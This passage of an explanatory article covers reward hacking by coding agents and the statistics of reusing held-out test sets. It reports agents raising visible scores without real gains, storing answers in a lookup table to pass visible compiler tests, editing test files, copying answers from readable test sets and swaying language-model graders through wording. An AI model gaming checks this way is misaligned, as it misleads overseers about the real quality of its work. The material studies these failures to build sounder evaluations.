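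The agents' notes suggest a reason. In some, the agent recommended programming interfaces it couldn't use, because it could act only through a browser. In map tasks, when the site failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated distances with a formula. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved the method to memory, and the earlier it was saved, the more often the agent reused it in later tasks. When Ye and colleagues added scoring rules, error messages and clearer instructions to the note-writing step, the agent recovered 31% of the loss.

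### Code agents with a visible and a hidden score

*Reward hacking* can be easier to measure when an agent optimises one score and researchers keep another hidden. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at ICLR 2026, does this with agents that repeatedly edit a program, run it and build on the versions that score well. The full study also appears as an appendix to a larger one by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), *SpecBench*. It used two kinds of task:

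- **GPU kernels (43 tasks):** the agent speeds up a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. The visible score is the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score is how fast whole neural networks train when they use it.
- **Algorithm problems (10 tasks):** the agent improves a program for a problem such as scheduling or packing. The visible score uses a limited set of test cases, and the hidden score uses the full set.

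Each agent had 100 steps per task and repeated each task three times. The study counts a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score didn't. The rates for the basic agent were:

| Model | GPU kernels | Algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The rates for algorithm problems are imprecise, with reported margins of up to 19 points. Across all versions of the agent, the rate was 73.8% for kernels and 46.8% for algorithm problems.

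The gap between the visible and hidden scores grew with more optimisation. On the kernel tasks, the success rate was 26.4 percentage points higher on the visible score than on the hidden score after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100. The abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but the main text describes them as the gap between the two success rates.

The definition probably overstates how often agents exploited the test. Suppose a kernel takes up 1% of training time and an agent makes it twice as fast. Training then speeds up by only about 0.5%, and measurement noise could make it look slower instead. The study would count this real improvement as reward hacking.

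The other four versions of the agent sometimes reviewed their own history for signs of reward hacking. With a 15% chance of review after each step, the rate of reward hacking on kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. The rate was 81.6% with a 10% chance and 79.9% with a 20% chance. There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting should work, so luck may explain part of the result. Reviewing each new best score lowered the rate on kernel tasks to 59.1% but raised it on algorithm problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

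In the main part of *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 larger projects, such as building a database. The visible tests cover each feature separately, and the hidden tests use the features together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each command and the pieces didn't work together. Failures like this were far more common than deliberate exploits.

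A gap between visible and hidden scores doesn't show what caused it. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents easy ways to cheat, such as editing the test files. Held-out tests did little to improve its detection of reward hacking, while a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases.

### When the held-out score becomes a target

The main objection to held-out checks is that using a held-out score to choose or reward agents turns it into another proxy. Suppose 100 agents each have a true success rate of 50%, and a designer tests each of them on 100 held-out levels. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so if the errors are independent across agents, the best score will typically be about 62%. The top-scoring agent is no better than the others and will score about 50% on new levels. Testing each agent on 10,000 levels would reduce the typical best score to about 51%.

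More levels don't help if the test can be exploited. In the *SpecBench* task of building a C compiler, one agent produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the program with the best visible score, which was a table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. If the agent could also read the hidden tests, a larger table would pass those too.

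A test set can also leave out some of the behavior that matters. Zhao and colleagues examined a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. The compiler passed every test in a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but only 83.3% of the hidden tests in *SpecBench*. Most of the failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the standard suite doesn't test for, so adding more valid programs to that suite wouldn't have revealed the problem.

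Selecting agents by a score doesn't always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrite the code around their language model and are selected by a numerical grade. The researchers then tested them on GPU kernels, which weren't part of the selection benchmark. The original agent hacked the reward in 55% of 38 cases, a later one in 39% and a still later one in 32%. The drop from 55% to 32% is only nine cases, and the experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused it.

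### Reusing held-out data

A theorem offers some protection against luck when someone reuses a held-out set. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) first demonstrates the danger with simulated data. The researchers generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, and split them equally between a training set and a held-out set. The attributes carried no information about the labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

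An analyst started with the 500 attributes that correlated best with the label in the training set, then kept those with a similar correlation in the held-out set. A classifier built from them scored over 63% on both sets. The score on the held-out set was misleading because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes.

The solution, called Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out set:

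1. The analyst submits a function that gives every data point a score between 0 and 1, such as whether a classifier labels it correctly.
2. The algorithm computes the average score on both sets.
3. If the averages differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training average.
4. Otherwise it returns the held-out average plus noise and deducts 1 from a budget B. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

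In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout used a threshold of 0.04 and prevented the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set. It works because of differential privacy, which limits how much changing one data point can alter the probability of any answer. So the analyst can learn about the population but very little about the quirks of the sample.

The formal guarantee is in a companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Suppose the analyst asks *m* questions, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers, and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth with probability at least 1 − β. With the theorem's constants, a held-out set of this size is enough:

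$$n = \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

The guarantee lasts until the analyst has submitted B functions that overfit the training set. The required size of the holdout set, *n*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the number of questions can grow exponentially with *n*. When B is large, another version of the bound allows B to grow almost as fast as *n*².

The formula requires 69 million data points for 1,000 questions, a budget of 10 and answers within 0.05 with 95% confidence. By a standard bound, using new data for every question would take about 2,100 points each, or 2.1 million in total. With the formula's constants and a small budget, reusing data requires fewer points only if the analyst asks more than about 3,000 questions for each unit of budget. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter constants are possible. Thresholdout worked in their experiment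 with 10,000 held-out points, so it can be useful with far fewer points than the theorem requires.

### Agents that gather their own data

The theorem assumes independent data points, so it fits held-out checks well when a program generates levels independently. An agent's score on each level can then serve as the function, and a designer can use Thresholdout to choose between agents. The theorem fits transitions less well, because consecutive moments in an episode are usually similar.

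Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) show in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* that, when data are correlated, methods that add noise to each answer can guarantee accuracy for only about *n* questions, compared with about *n*² for independent data. This limit holds even if every question is one that a new sample would answer accurately. Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022) prove in *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* that differential privacy still protects against overfitting in some cases where the dependence is limited. A cautious designer could count episodes instead of transitions, so that 100 episodes of 1,000 steps give 100 data points rather than 100,000.

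The guarantee also covers only the situations that the held-out data came from. If the agent later finds a new room, the held-out transitions contain nothing about it, so an error estimate that is accurate for the old rooms can't be used to judge what the agent has learned about the new one.

If a designer tries to solve this by holding out some of the agent's own experience, the agent's choices can bias the held-out data. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The agent pulls it once, and pulls it again only if the first reward was 1. The agent's average reward is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0.375, although the lever's true average is 0.5.

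*Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy* (Neel and Roth, 2018) proves that this bias stays small if the agent chooses its actions in a differentially private way. The proof treats the rewards as a table filled in before the agent starts, with each action revealing one entry. This covers choices between levers, where pulling one doesn't affect the rewards from the others. In a maze, an action changes what the agent can see and do next, so the result doesn't directly apply.

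Differential privacy also doesn't prevent tampering. It limits how much the agent can learn about the held-out data from the answers it receives, but an agent that can open the file can read the data directly.

### Rotating sets and separate evaluators

A simulator can generate new levels with almost no effort, so a designer can use new ones for each round of selection and save a final set for a single test at the end. When levels are scarce, the designer can split them into sets. Ten sets of 100 levels allow ten rounds of selection, and each set can join the training data after use. But the standard error of a 50% success rate rises from 1.6 percentage points on all 1,000 levels to 5 percentage points on a set of 100.

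Another option is to reveal less about each score. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions a method by Blum and Hardt for keeping competition leaderboards accurate while entrants reuse the same held-out set. The method's guarantee depends on the length of the shortest description of everything the leaderboard reveals.

Testing on new levels from the same generator corrects for luck but keeps the generator's flaws. Finding those flaws requires a different kind of test, such as one with an added trap or levels built by another team. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* exposed the compiler that accepted invalid programs in this way.

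The agent also shouldn't be able to change the evaluator or read the answers. In *BAITBENCH*, the evaluator is read-only, but the agent can still open the test set and copy the answers. Keeping the answers and the scoring program on a separate machine would prevent this.

Isolation is harder when the evaluator has to judge what the agent writes. A language model that grades an essay has to read it, so the agent can influence the grade through its choice of words.
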